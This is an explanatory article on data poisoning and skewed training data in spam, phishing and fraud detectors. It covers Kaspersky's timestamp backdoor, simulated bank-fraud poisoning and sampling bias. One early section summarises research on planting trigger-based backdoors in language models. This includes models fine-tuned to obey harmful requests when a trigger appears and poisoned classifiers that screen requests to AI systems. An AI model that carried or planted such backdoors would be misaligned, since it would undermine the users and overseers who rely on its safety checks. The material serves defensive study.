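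### An attack on Kaspersky's quarantine filter

*How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*, on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, describes the company's attempt to poison one of its own filters with correctly labelled messages. The filter, DeepQuarantine, is a neural network that holds back suspicious emails until the company has updated its rules and can scan them again. It looks only at technical headers: their order, the name of the sender's mail program, and the Message-Id, an identifier that the mail program generates. Kaspersky's main anti-spam engine labels the training messages automatically.

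In the researchers' scenario, an attacker wants DeepQuarantine to hold back all mail from a rival company. The attacker finds out what headers the rival's mail program produces, copies them onto messages full of blatant advertising or known phishing links, and sends these to Kaspersky's customers. The engine correctly labels the messages as spam, and their headers go into the training data with that label.

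The researchers simulated this by adding such headers to the training and test data. Once the headers appeared in more than 5% of the data, the network tended strongly to quarantine the rival's genuine mail. Precision and recall (the share of spam that the filter catches) stayed almost the same, so the poisoned version could have passed its tests and gone into service. But 5% of a training set of 100 million emails is 5 million messages, and Kaspersky thinks its monitoring would probably detect that many.

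With a backdoor, the attack needed much less poisoned data, only 0.1% of the total, or 100,000 messages out of 100 million. Some mail programs write the time of sending into the Message-Id, so the researchers gave the poisoned headers a timestamp matching the day the new model would go into service. With more poisoned data, the network came to rely on the timestamp and also quarantined mail from other companies whose identifiers began with a timestamp, which might give the attack away.

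An attacker is unlikely to know the release date, so the researchers also tried a timestamp one year ahead. This time nothing showed up in testing. A trial run with a few customers would also have missed the problem, since no one was yet sending mail with those timestamps. The delayed attack would work only if the poisoned model, or a successor trained on the same examples, was still in use a year later.

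The difference between 5% and 0.1% fits the pattern of the rare words in SpamBayes. The rival company's genuine emails have the same headers and are labelled "legitimate" in the training data, so the attacker has to outweigh them. No legitimate email carries tomorrow's timestamp, so no training example contradicts the attacker's.

### Detectors built on language models

Developers build many newer detectors by fine-tuning a language model, which means taking a neural network already trained on a huge amount of text and training it further on a much smaller set of labelled messages. Such a detector can learn a misleading rule from correctly labelled messages, even without an attacker. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) checked the training data of phishing detectors of this type for text that resembled an attempt to manipulate a classifier. About 7% of messages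 in a set of recent phishing emails contained such text, but it was much more common in the Enron mail, because office workers write informally and give each other instructions. The study concludes that the detector had learned to associate instructions and odd formatting with legitimate mail. The evidence is indirect, since one of the fine-tuned detectors did the checking.

The phrase "data poisoning" can be misleading in this literature. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, report that spam filters built on the older language models GPT-2 and BERT are susceptible to it, but they trained each filter on one collection of messages and tested it on another, without planting anything in the training data. Their results show how skewed training data affects a filter, not what an attacker could do to it.

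*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) describes an attack on language models fine-tuned to classify security alerts as malicious or benign. The attack was meant to make the models ignore malicious alerts from one particular user.

| Model | Training data | Accuracy on validation alerts | Target user's malicious alerts classed as benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | Clean | 96% | 20% |
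| Llama-3.1 | Poisoned | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3 | Clean | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen3 | Poisoned | 82.7% | 100% |

The 100% is less impressive for Qwen3, which already missed most of these alerts after clean training. The effect on Llama-3.1 was much larger, but the model also lost 13 points of accuracy, which an operator would have noticed by comparing it with the old model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned examples an attacker needs. They trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on text that included documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. With 250 such documents, every model learned to produce gibberish after the phrase, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the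 smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. A hundred were not enough. When the researchers fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests containing a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

The SpamBayes formula gives some idea of why clean data may not dilute a trigger. If a word appears in no legitimate message, a single attack message gives it a raw score of 1, and its smoothed score depends only on the number of attack messages. With x = 0.5 and s = 1, nine attack messages bring the smoothed score to 0.95, however large the training set. Neural networks don't count words like this, and Souly and colleagues suggest that a model instead has to make a certain number of successive updates on poisoned examples to learn the behaviour.

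The number of poisoned examples needed also seems to stay nearly constant for classifiers. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that a small, fixed number of falsely labelled examples could plant a backdoor in classifiers that screen requests to AI systems for dangerous content, although the training sets differed only fourfold in size. Not all poisoning works this way. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack that gives a text-generating model a hidden preference. The strength of that attack depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000.

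An attack without a trigger, which tries to make a model worse in general, also seems to depend on the share. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of the text on which language models trained and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage Δ grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share ε:

Δ ≈ C ε^a

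If the effect of poison on training were mathematically smooth, the exponent a would normally be 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues attribute this to data in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. A learner has to use those examples to get that information, which gives poison more influence. In a simplified regression model that they solve exactly, the exponent can be as low as q/(q + 2), where a smaller q means extreme values are more common. With q = 2 this minimum is one half, at which cutting the poison by a factor of 100 would reduce the damage only tenfold. Applying this result to real language models requires an assumption about how they train.

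For a spam filter built on a language model, an attack like the dictionary attack probably gets harder as the training data grows, while a backdoor may not. But the backdoor results above don't establish how many correctly labelled messages a spammer would need. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, note that researchers generally consider correctly labelled backdoors harder than mislabelled ones. If an obvious advertisement is labelled "legitimate", only the trigger can explain the label, so training pushes the model to learn it. If the message really is legitimate, its ordinary content already explains the label, so the trigger adds little.

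In return, the attacker gains secrecy, because a person who checks the training data finds nothing wrong with the labels. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) goes further and hides the trigger in the writing style, so that the planted text looks like the rest of the data. Kaspersky's attack also used only true labels, but it avoided the difficulty that Kirci and Gursoy describe because DeepQuarantine doesn't process the body of an email. The advertising that justified the label "spam" was in the body, so the forged headers were the only input that could account for the label.

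## Frauds that enter the training data as legitimate payments

A spammer can rely on the operator to collect the attack messages, because a spam filter often learns from whatever arrives. Poisoning a fraud detector is harder because the bank labels each payment itself. If its detector or an investigator recognises a fraud, the payment enters the training data as fraud and helps the detector catch similar ones. A thief with a stolen password doesn't have the access needed to flip labels at random, as Kure and colleagues did in insurance data. The fraudster has to get a fraud past the detector first. If nobody disputes the payment, the bank records it as legitimate, and the successful evasion becomes poisoning when the bank next retrains the detector.

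If 90 of the 200 transfers of €500 to €1,000 to new payees in the training data were frauds, such transfers score 45%, and a detector with a 50% threshold lets them through. A fraudster now makes 40 more. If the bank recognises them all as fraud, 130 of the 240 are frauds, the score rises to 54%, and the retrained detector blocks such transfers. If the bank misses them all, the score falls to 37.5%. Many classifiers also apply what they learn to similar payments, so transfers slightly above €1,000 may score lower too, and the fraudster can try those next.

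A missed fraud also changes the customer's record, even before retraining. Detectors compare each payment with the customer's earlier ones, excluding known frauds, so a missed fraud stays in the comparison. If a customer has made five transfers averaging €200, one missed fraud of €500 raises the average to €250, which makes a second fraud of €500 look less unusual.

A victim's complaint can correct the label, but it may come too late. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that when labels are delayed, poisoned data may enter a retraining batch before anyone notices. The damage may also build up slowly and then jump. Zeng and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Zhan and colleagues in which an attacker added a few malicious examples before each retraining. On artificial data with two features, the error rate was 0.21% after five rounds, 0.73% after ten and 30%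 after fifteen. If a bank's error rate followed the same pattern, a check after the tenth round would find little wrong, but real payment data is far more complex and the timing could be different.

### A simulated attack on an Italian bank

*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) observed that most published attacks target systems that never retrain. Paladini, Monti and colleagues studied retraining in *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023), which they believed was the first work on poisoning fraud detectors. They used about a million anonymised transfers by customers of an Italian bank, in data sets from 2012–13 and 2014–15. Real frauds were scarce, so they added synthetic ones until frauds made up about 1% of each set.

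They built six detection systems on the later data:

- logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability
- a linear support vector machine
- a small neural network
- a random forest
- XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it
- a hybrid of the random forest and an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reconstruct normal data and does badly on data unlike it

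The researchers tuned these systems to flag payments readily. In a test, the systems caught at least 90% of ordinary frauds, but only 12% to 21% of the payments they flagged were fraudulent.

The simulated fraudster has malware on the devices of thirty customers, so he can watch their transfers and make new ones in their names. He controls the amount, time and number of transfers, while the bank computes most of the other features from the customer's history. To avoid wasting attempts, he trains a stand-in detector on the older data set and tests each planned fraud on it. If the stand-in flags the fraud, he lowers the amount and tries again until the amount is too small to be worth stealing. In tests where the fraudster lacked full knowledge of the bank's system, the stand-in rejected about nine in ten of the planned frauds.

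He then makes the transfers that passed. If the bank flags one, it freezes that victim's account, and he can't steal any more from it. Transfers that the bank misses enter its training data as legitimate. He waits until the bank retrains its model and then tries larger amounts. A cautious fraudster raises the amounts by 75% a round and a greedy one by 175%, within fixed limits, and a third type falls in between.

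Paladini and colleagues simulated two months of this for fraudsters with three levels of knowledge. With no knowledge of the bank's system, the fraudster has only his victims' past transfers. With partial knowledge, he also knows which features the bank uses and when it retrains. With full knowledge, his stand-in is an exact copy of the bank's detector. They ran each simulation three times and averaged the results. The table gives the average loss over the three strategies, in thousands of euros, with retraining every two weeks.

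| Detection system | No knowledge | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 256 | 316 | 673 |
| Neural network | 267 | 276 | 502 |
| Support vector machine | 291 | 251 | 920 |
| XGBoost | 187 | 158 | 424 |
| Random forest | 55 | 81 | 294 |
| Random forest with autoencoder | 53 | 57 | 274 |

When the fraudster lacked full knowledge of the detection system, the bank eventually caught a fraud against 53% to 91% of the victims and froze their accounts. It still lost between €41,995 and €388,342, depending on the system and the fraudster's strategy. Knowing the features and the retraining schedule didn't consistently help the fraudster. The bank never caught a fraudster with full knowledge, and the greedy strategy took €1,029,231 from it when it used the support vector machine. The missed frauds made up only about one to four in every 10,000 payments.

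### How much of the loss came from poisoning

These losses combine evasion and poisoning, which can't be separated because Paladini and colleagues did not run the attack against a detector that never retrains. Losses grew from week to week, but the fraudster was programmed to ask for more each round, so they would probably have grown somewhat even if retraining had no effect. Retraining every week instead of every two weeks made no substantial difference, except that a fully informed fraudster stole nearly twice as much from the bank that used the neural network.

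The simulation also makes the attack easier than it would be in practice. The bank protects a victim only if its own detector flags a fraud, and customers never report missing money. The loss of €1,029,231 averages about €34,000 for each of the thirty victims within two months, and some of them would surely have noticed. Their complaints would have stopped the thefts and corrected the labels. The stand-in model also learned from the same bank's data, which a real fraudster would struggle to get. Paladini and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the attack with two data sets that differ more.

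Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) object in *FRAUD-RLA* that earlier attacks of this type also relied on the victim's payment history. Getting that history usually means infecting the victim's device, which is much harder than stealing or copying a card and limits how many people a criminal can attack. A card thief has a limited number of cards, and the bank may block any of them after a failed attempt. Retraining can also work against the thief, because a pattern that passed last week may fail once the model has changed. The objection matters most for card fraud. It matters less for online banking fraud, the kind Paladini and colleagues simulated, because malware that steals banking credentials is a common tool there.

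Lunghi and colleagues designed an attack that needs no payment history and learns from which frauds succeed. They found it effective against two fraud detection systems, but it is designed only to evade detection. Their work makes getting frauds past the detector, the first step in poisoning, look easier, but it does not show what happens after the system is retrained.

### Does adding an autoencoder help?

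The hybrid comes closest in the study to testing whether learning normal behaviour protects a fraud detector, because the researchers also tested the same random forest alone. With two-weekly retraining, the hybrid lost less than the random forest alone in seven of the nine combinations of fraudster knowledge and strategy. The gap was sometimes small. Against a greedy fraudster with no knowledge, the hybrid lost €62,549 and the random forest €65,107. The largest proportional gap was against a greedy fraudster with partial knowledge, where the hybrid lost €60,338 and the random forest €105,473. The random forest did better against a cautious fraudster with no knowledge and against the middle strategy with full knowledge.

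Part of the hybrid's lead may come from a stricter setting. Both systems caught about 94% of ordinary frauds, but the hybrid wrongly flagged 9.4% of legitimate payments, compared with 7.3% for the random forest. A detector that flags more payments overall will usually stop more of the fraudster's too.

Chance could also account for much of the gap. In another experiment, Paladini and colleagues tried two anomaly detectors, one of them an autoencoder, as an added defence for the six systems. They adapted a method that uses a small set of trusted data to find poisoned examples that look out of place. The effect on average losses ranged from a 32% fall to a 46% rise, with no consistent pattern, and the researchers attributed the swings to which victims the fraudster happened to pick. The hybrid's average losses were lower than the random forest's by 3% when the fraudster had no knowledge, 30%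 with partial knowledge and 7% with full knowledge, and all three differences fall within that range.

The researchers had expected the added anomaly detectors to fail because the fraudster copies each victim's habits, so his transfers are not outliers among ordinary payments. The same reasoning suggests that an autoencoder used as the main detector would also struggle, but the study didn't test one on its own.

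### Training on artificial frauds

The defence that Paladini and colleagues propose gives the classifier more labelled examples of fraud before any attack. It relies on the fact that a fraudster can copy a customer's usual amounts and times but has to send the money to a different account, often over a different connection. It works in four steps:

1. The bank trains its detector as usual.
2. It takes random legitimate transfers, keeps the amount and time, and replaces the recipient's account and the connection details. In one example, a €3,100 transfer to an Italian account becomes a transfer of the same amount at the same moment to a Spanish account.
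3. It runs these artificial frauds through the detector and keeps those that pass as legitimate.
4. It puts them in the training data in place of the originals, labels them as fraud and trains the detector again.

The bank repeats this at every retraining. The researchers set the share of artificial frauds between 10% and 50%, depending on the system. The next table shows the average amount the fraudster still stole, in thousands of euros, with the change from the undefended system in brackets.

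| Detection system | No knowledge | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 63 (−75%) | 87 (−72%) | 295 (−56%) |
| Neural network | 114 (−57%) | 97 (−65%) | 326 (−35%) |
| Support vector machine | 25 (−91%) | 36 (−86%) | 247 (−73%) |
| XGBoost | 1 (−99%) | 0 (−100%) | 102 (−76%) |
| Random forest | 4 (−93%) | 14 (−83%) | 89 (−70%) |
| Random forest with autoencoder | 49 (−6%) | 25 (−56%) | 207 (−24%) |

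The hybrid gained least from the defence. Against a cautious fraudster with no knowledge, its loss rose from €46,622 to €61,491. Before the defence it had the lowest average losses of the six systems, but afterwards it did worse than both the plain random forest and XGBoost at every level of fraudster knowledge. In this study, adding labelled frauds improved a classifier far more than adding an autoencoder did.

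The gain came with 13% to 83% more false positives, depending on the system. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of legitimate payments would instead flag 5.7% to 9.1%, adding roughly 700 to 4,100 alerts per 100,000 legitimate payments. Few banks have enough investigators to review that many, so most would have to raise the threshold and give up some of the gain.

The defence also works mainly against a fraudster's first attempt. Once a fraud had slipped through, the fraudster's takings sometimes grew faster each week than they did without the defence, and Paladini and colleagues suggest that a different method may be needed at that stage. They assume that the bank starts with clean data and knows roughly how such attacks work. The artificial frauds closely resemble the simulated attack, since both keep a customer's usual amounts and times and change the recipient, so a fraudster who uses other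 methods might do better than the table suggests.

A more recent system, described in *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), infers from past frauds how criminals choose payments and adapt to the payment system's responses, then generates new fraud sequences for training the detector. In tests at the payment company Ant International, it outperformed other methods of generating frauds. The aim is to cover more kinds of fraud, and the tests don't measure resistance to poisoning.

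### Buying a good reputation

A fraudster can get misleading examples into an online shop's training data without evading its detector. F-Secure's *Data poisoning in action* describes a shop whose detector predicts whether a customer will pay for an order. The fraudster opens an account and pays for several orders, using the name, address and other details he plans to use later. The shop correctly records these orders as legitimate. After the shop next retrains the detector, he orders again from the same account and doesn't pay.

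The fraudster pays for the early orders but keeps the goods. Like the watch seller's harmless message, these orders are correctly labeled. F-Secure also describes ways to change labels afterwards. A fraudster can pay late, which changes an order's label from fraud to legitimate, or complain to customer support that the shop misjudged him.

F-Secure tested how many planted examples an attacker would need, using 200 artificial data points with two features each. Making the model misclassify one chosen case took 21 planted points with logistic regression and 12 with a support vector machine with a curved boundary. Reducing the models' overall accuracy took 100 points, according to Help Net Security's *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms*. Logistic regression fell from 91.5% to 53%, little better than chance, and the support vector machine fell from 95% to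 81.5%.

The more flexible model resisted general damage better but was easier to fool about a single case. It can bend its boundary around a few odd examples with little effect on other cases, whereas moving a straight boundary affects many of them. A fraudster who wants only his own orders approved therefore benefits from a flexible model. Twelve points were 6% of the original training data. No fraudster could reach that share in a large shop, but he may not need to, because few genuine orders share his name and address.

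### Networks of accounts

Many newer fraud detectors treat accounts as points in a network and payments as links between them, and judge an account partly by its neighbours. A fraudster can therefore also look legitimate through the accounts he deals with. *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack* (2025) describes a backdoor in such a model, triggered by a connection to a particular account. In its cryptocurrency example, the fraudster only has to use the same smart contract (a program that runs on the blockchain) as the trigger account, and the poisoned model classes his account as legitimate. He can extend the effect to accounts he doesn't control by creating a copy of the trigger account and linking it to them.

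In *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026) also studied evasion in payment networks. They rerouted payments to hide money laundering from a detector that stayed fixed. Training the detector on such rerouted payments made it more robust, which fits the gains Paladini and colleagues got from artificial frauds.

Unreported frauds can also enter the training data of a network detector that uses no fraud labels, as examples of normal behaviour. Bayram and Cordy (2026), in *Feature-Context Consistency*, trained such a detector, which checks whether an account resembles the accounts it deals with. In tests on Ethereum phishing data and on banned Reddit users, it distinguished legitimate accounts well from four kinds of fraudulent account designed to evade it. But they trained it on accounts that they assumed were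 legitimate. In practice, these would be accounts with no abuse report after a waiting period, which would include any fraudulent account that nobody had reported by then.

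## Training data that is skewed without an attacker

The owner of an unreported fraudulent account may never have thought about training data, so the account's effect on the detector is skew, not poisoning. Skew can do the same damage, and only the intent differs. This makes the term "model skewing" confusing, since Bursztein uses it for the false "not spam" reports that spammers deliberately sent to Gmail.

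Phishing sites can corrupt training data even when the criminals behind them only want to avoid detection. Many of these sites use cloaking, which means showing a harmless page to any visitor that looks like a security scanner. A program that collects phishing pages for a training set may then save the harmless page with the label "phishing". Dalton, Pargi and colleagues warn in *PhreshPhish* (2025) that such pages can poison a model.

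### Classifiers that learn where the data came from

The attacks and legitimate cases in a training set rarely come from the same source. A researcher might take phishing from a public feed and legitimate mail from an old company archive, and a classifier trained on the two may learn to tell the sources apart instead of detecting phishing. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found sampling bias, meaning data that doesn't represent the real problem, at least partly present in 90% of them.

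Arp and colleagues measured how this skew affects Android malware detection. AndroZoo is a collection of more than 11 million apps, most of them from Google Play, but about 70% of the apps that at least ten antivirus engines flag come from Chinese app stores. A careless sample therefore gets most of its benign apps from one source and most of its malware from another. The researchers trained classifiers on 10,000 benign apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese stores, then replaced the malicious apps with 1,000 from Google Play. They used two sets of features from earlier detectors, DREBIN and OPSEQS.

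| Features | Source of the malware | Malware caught | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Chinese stores | 96.4% | 96.8% | 99.4% |
| DREBIN | Google Play | 84.6% | 93.0% | 98.0% |
| OPSEQS | Chinese stores | 88.3% | 82.2% | 97.2% |
| OPSEQS | Google Play | 73.4% | 71.3% | 94.8% |

The web address of Google Play was one of the five strongest signs that an app was benign, so the classifier was partly identifying which store an app came from. Accuracy showed little of the loss because a classifier that called every app benign would already be 91% accurate. Malware in Google Play may also be harder to spot because it has got past Google's own checks, which could explain some of the drop.

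Phishing research has had the same problem with web addresses. Researchers often took legitimate addresses from Alexa's list of popular sites, which gave only domain names, and phishing ones from feeds that give complete addresses. The survey *SOK* (2019) warned that this inflates results because the two are so easy to tell apart. *Reliability and Robustness analysis of Machine Learning based Phishing URL Detectors* (2020) gives the example of Netflix, whose home page was on Alexa's list while its login page was not. To fix this, the study crawled 1,500 of the listed sites and collected the addresses of their inner pages.

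*A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (Ismail, Ibrahim and Mahmoud, 2026) reports that a model trained mostly on addresses beginning with "www" classified Google's home page as phishing when the address lacked the "www". The best of the paper's models was 99.8% accurate on held-out addresses from the same data. The system now approves the 10,000 most popular domains before running any model, and when a user asks for a scan, it ignores the score from the model that misclassified Google.

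Their email classifier at first caught only 0.8% of real phishing messages that it hadn't trained on. After the team rebuilt the training set, it caught 87.3%. They capped each source so that no collection's vocabulary could dominate, paired phishing messages with nearly identical legitimate ones, and moved about 85% of their real phishing collections into training. The last change may explain much of the gain, because the test messages came from the same collections. The test set also had only 369 messages.

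Training on more sources doesn't always help. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* compared language models trained only on the Enron mail with models trained on three collections together. Meta's Llama 3.1 had an F1 score of 0.78 when it was trained and tested on Enron alone, but only 0.66 when it was trained and tested on the three collections. The varied test was harder, but Google's Gemma 2 scored 0.91 on it.

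In some collections, many of the phishing examples aren't phishing. Phishing sites disappear quickly, and a program that visits one too late saves an error page. Dalton and colleagues removed 65.5% of the 27,280 phishing pages in an older collection, mostly because of titles such as "404 Not Found", and 43.8% of those in a newer one. In the older collection, they removed 12,715 phishing pages and 5,018 legitimate ones for bad titles. A classifier trained on this data could therefore learn that an error page is probably phishing, and be right 72% of the time.

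### Too much phishing in the training set

Training sets usually contain a far larger share of attacks than real traffic does, partly because a classifier can't learn much from a handful of them. As a result, its scores are too high. If half the training messages were phishing, the classifier scores each new message as if half of all real messages were phishing.

Bayes' rule gives a correction. Let b be the share of phishing in the training data and r the share in real traffic. If phishing and legitimate messages otherwise look the same in both, a score of p should become

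p′ = p(r/b) / [p(r/b) + (1 − p)(1 − r)/(1 − b)]

This multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by a constant. If phishing makes up half of the training data but 1% of the data in use, the odds shrink by a factor of 99.

| Score after training on half phishing | Corrected, 1% phishing in use | Corrected, 0.1% phishing in use |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 50% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 91% | 50% |

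Ismail and colleagues trained their address model on data that was 54.8% phishing, but they put the share in real incoming traffic at about 1%. They use a threshold of 0.85, which they call conservative. If the model's scores are accurate for the training mix, an address that scores 0.85 has only a 4.5% chance of being phishing in real traffic. The threshold would have to be 0.992 for that chance to reach 50%. They plan to recalibrate the model on real traffic.

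The same method works with more than two classes. They trained their email classifier on 40% legitimate mail, 40% phishing and 20% spam, but estimate that a real inbox contains 85%, 5% and 10%. The correction multiplies each class's score by the ratio of its real share to its training share, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. A message that scored 80% for phishing and 10% for each of the other classes comes out at 28% phishing and 59% legitimate, so its label changes from phishing to legitimate.

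The correction works only if the operator has a decent estimate of the real share of phishing and the phishing in the training set resembles the phishing in use. It also leaves messages in the same order, so it can't make a weak classifier separate them any better. Dalton and colleagues tested several detectors on web pages with different shares of phishing and showed how weak a classifier can be when phishing is rare. They noted that well-known studies had used test sets that were half phishing. The table gives the precision of two of the detectors when they catch 90% of the phishing pages.

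| Share of phishing pages | Linear classifier | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 89.6% | 97.5% |
| 5% | 59.5% | 85.8% |
| 1% | 21.9% | 54.3% |
| 0.1% | 3.0% | 15.6% |
| 0.05% | 1.5% | 8.9% |

Precision falls from row to row because phishing pages become rarer, not because either detector gets worse. Calculated from these figures, the false positive rate stays at about 3% for the linear classifier and below 1% for the language model. The two seem to perform similarly when 24% of pages are phishing, but at 0.05% the linear classifier blocks about 66 legitimate pages for every phishing page it stops, compared with about ten for the language model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the team used without any training on the task, reached a precision of 3.9% at that share.

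### Learning from the future

A random split of a data set into training and test examples puts some later attacks into the training set. The test score then counts detections of campaigns for which the detector would have had no training examples in use. Arp and colleagues call this temporal snooping. They found data snooping, the broader problem, at least partly present in 73% of the 30 papers they reviewed.

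Near-copies cause similar trouble, because criminals build many phishing sites from the same kits. Dalton and colleagues collected pages from July 2024 to December 2025, tested only on pages later than the training data, and dropped any test page that closely resembled a training page. Ismail and colleagues kept all messages from each email campaign on the same side of the training-test split.

Testing strictly forward in time also shows how quickly a detector ages. *DRIFT* (2026) reports such a test for domain names that malware generates automatically, usually to reach the computers that control it. Three detectors were trained on data up to a given year and then tested on domains from each later year up to 2025. The share of malicious domains they missed rose sharply as the gap between training and testing widened. Newer training data helped only briefly, since models trained on 2023 data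 began with low error rates but deteriorated within one or two years. Phishing detectors may age differently, because a phishing message still has to ask for a password or a payment, whereas a new domain-generating program can produce names with nothing in common with the old ones.

### Phishing written by language models

Criminals can now use language models to write messages without the spelling mistakes and clumsy phrases that used to help detectors. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) tests how this affects detectors trained on older mail. The detectors were ModernBERT, a mid-sized language model, and several smaller neural networks. The table shows results for ModernBERT and one of the smaller networks, a BiLSTM.

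| Trained on | Tested on | ModernBERT accuracy | BiLSTM accuracy | BiLSTM precision | Phishing caught by BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real mail | Real mail | 99.2% | 90.5% | 89.8% | 89.3% |
| Real mail | Machine-written | 87.3% | 77.6% | 67.9% | 97.4% |
| Machine-written | Real mail | 94.0% | 75.6% | 92.0% | 51.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.0% | 92.5% | 93.0% | 90.4% |

The small network trained on real mail caught 97% of the machine-written phishing but lost accuracy through false alarms. Its figures imply that it flagged about 39% of the legitimate messages, up from about 9% on real mail. The machine-written collection includes 6,242 legitimate messages, so the network may have treated fluent machine prose itself as a sign of phishing. The opposite mismatch was more dangerous, because a network trained only on machine-written mail missed half of the real phishing.

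Training on both kinds repaired nearly all of the damage, but the 99% scores may overstate how well the detectors work. In the pool of real mail that Eskandarian and colleagues gathered, 98% of the legitimate messages came from the Enron archive of the early 2000s, and most of the phishing came from a collection released in December 2024. If the sample they used kept that pattern, a classifier could score well by recognising which decade a message came from.

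In *SoK*, a survey that includes its own tests, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran ten existing detectors on human-written and machine-written messages without retraining them. They scored each detector with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Nine of the ten did worse on the machine-written messages. SecureNet, the best on human-written phishing, fell from 0.78 to 0.53. Chen and colleagues caution that the two sets of messages differ in more than who or what wrote them, so this comparison can't show how much of the drop is due to the language models.

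Two narrower comparisons avoid that problem. The first kept the prompts and procedure the same and changed only the language model that wrote the phishing, and every detector's results changed. SecureNet caught 7.4% of the phishing written by DeepSeek, while a decision-tree detector using XGBoost caught 87.8%. But both had a correlation of about 0.20 on these messages, so the XGBoost detector was presumably also flagging a lot of legitimate mail. In the second comparison, three programs rewrote the same 1,600 phishing messages. SecureNet scored 0.74 when the rewriting mainly swapped in synonyms and 0.46 when a language model rewrote the messages freely.

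The messages that SecureNet caught but another detector, PhishingV3, missed were 23 to 41 percentage points less likely to contain urgent wording than those both caught. Free rewriting can remove such cues without changing what the victim has to do. Chen and colleagues found that machine-written text scored higher for persuasion than human text, often with a larger increase in legitimate messages than in phishing. That would help explain the false alarms Eskandarian and colleagues found. Retraining on machine-written mail should help, but a detector that has learned the style of one language model may still fail on another's.

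### Blocked customers who return as fraudsters

In fraud detection, the detector's own decisions also skew the next training set. If a bank refuses to open an account because its detector suspects fraud, nobody learns whether the applicant was honest. According to *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022), it is common to count such applications as fraud anyway when training later models.

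Suppose a bank receives 100,000 applications, 1,000 of them fraudulent. Its detector catches half the frauds and wrongly flags 5% of the honest applicants, so the bank turns away 500 fraudsters and 4,950 honest people. The other 500 frauds are discovered later. The next training set has 5,950 applications labelled as fraud, 83% of them from honest people.

The bank's own tests will not show this, because when the new detector flags people who resemble earlier rejected applicants, the bank counts each one as a fraud caught. The bank then sets the threshold so that the detector flags 5% of the applicants the bank still believes to be honest. If each new detector flagged everyone like those already rejected plus 5% of the rest, the actual false positive rate would rise over four rounds from 5% to 9.8%, 14.3% and then 18.5%.

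Pombal and colleagues simulated the loop with more than 500,000 real applications received by a large bank over eight months, about 1% of them fraudulent. They trained the first model on three months of data, moved forward a month at a time, and added the applications each model flagged to the training data, labelled as fraud. They always aimed for a false positive rate of 5% when setting the threshold. By the last of the four rounds, the actual false positive rate had roughly tripled, and among older applicants it had risen from 8% to 30%. The gap between older and younger applicants still tended to widen when each group had its own threshold, meant to equalise their rates. Discarding the oldest training data brought the believed and actual rates closer together but made the two groups more unequal.

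Account opening is close to the worst case, because the firm usually never learns whether an application it refused was fraudulent. Card payments are less affected, because investigators can ask cardholders about some of the flagged payments.

Late labels skew the data the other way, by making fraud look legitimate. Suppose 120 of 200 recent transfers of some new kind were frauds, a share of 60%. If victims have reported 70% of the frauds by the time the bank retrains, only 84 are labeled as fraud. The detector then learns to score such transfers at 42%, and with a 50% threshold it lets them through. The delay mostly hides the newest kinds of fraud, because there has been more time to label the older ones. Arp and colleagues suggest waiting until labels have settled, although that means training on older data.

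### What an attacker gains from skew

An attacker can exploit skewed training data without touching it. A classifier will give low scores in any region where its training data had legitimate cases and no attacks, whatever the attacker does there. Public data sets make some of these gaps easy to guess. A malware author could add a link to Google Play, and a phisher could put "www" in front of an address or write like an Enron employee. Arp and colleagues note that a model relying on only a few features may be easier to evade, and classifiers that have learned to recognise their data sources often rely on only a few.

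New products leave gaps in the training data because the operator has no past attacks on them to learn from. Bursztein writes that attackers are very quick to probe new features, and that a sudden rise in profits can also attract them quickly. When the price of bitcoin passed $10,000 in late 2017, criminals used stolen cards and hijacked accounts to mine cryptocurrency on Google's cloud computers. Google had not foreseen abuse on that scale.

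Pombal and colleagues tested what happens when fraudsters abandon a pattern that the detector relies on. They added two artificial features to the bank's data that made fraud easy to recognise in one group of applicants. In the test data, these features no longer helped identify fraud. Models trained with the features did worse than models that never had them, because they had relied on the easy signal and failed to learn useful patterns in the rest of the data.

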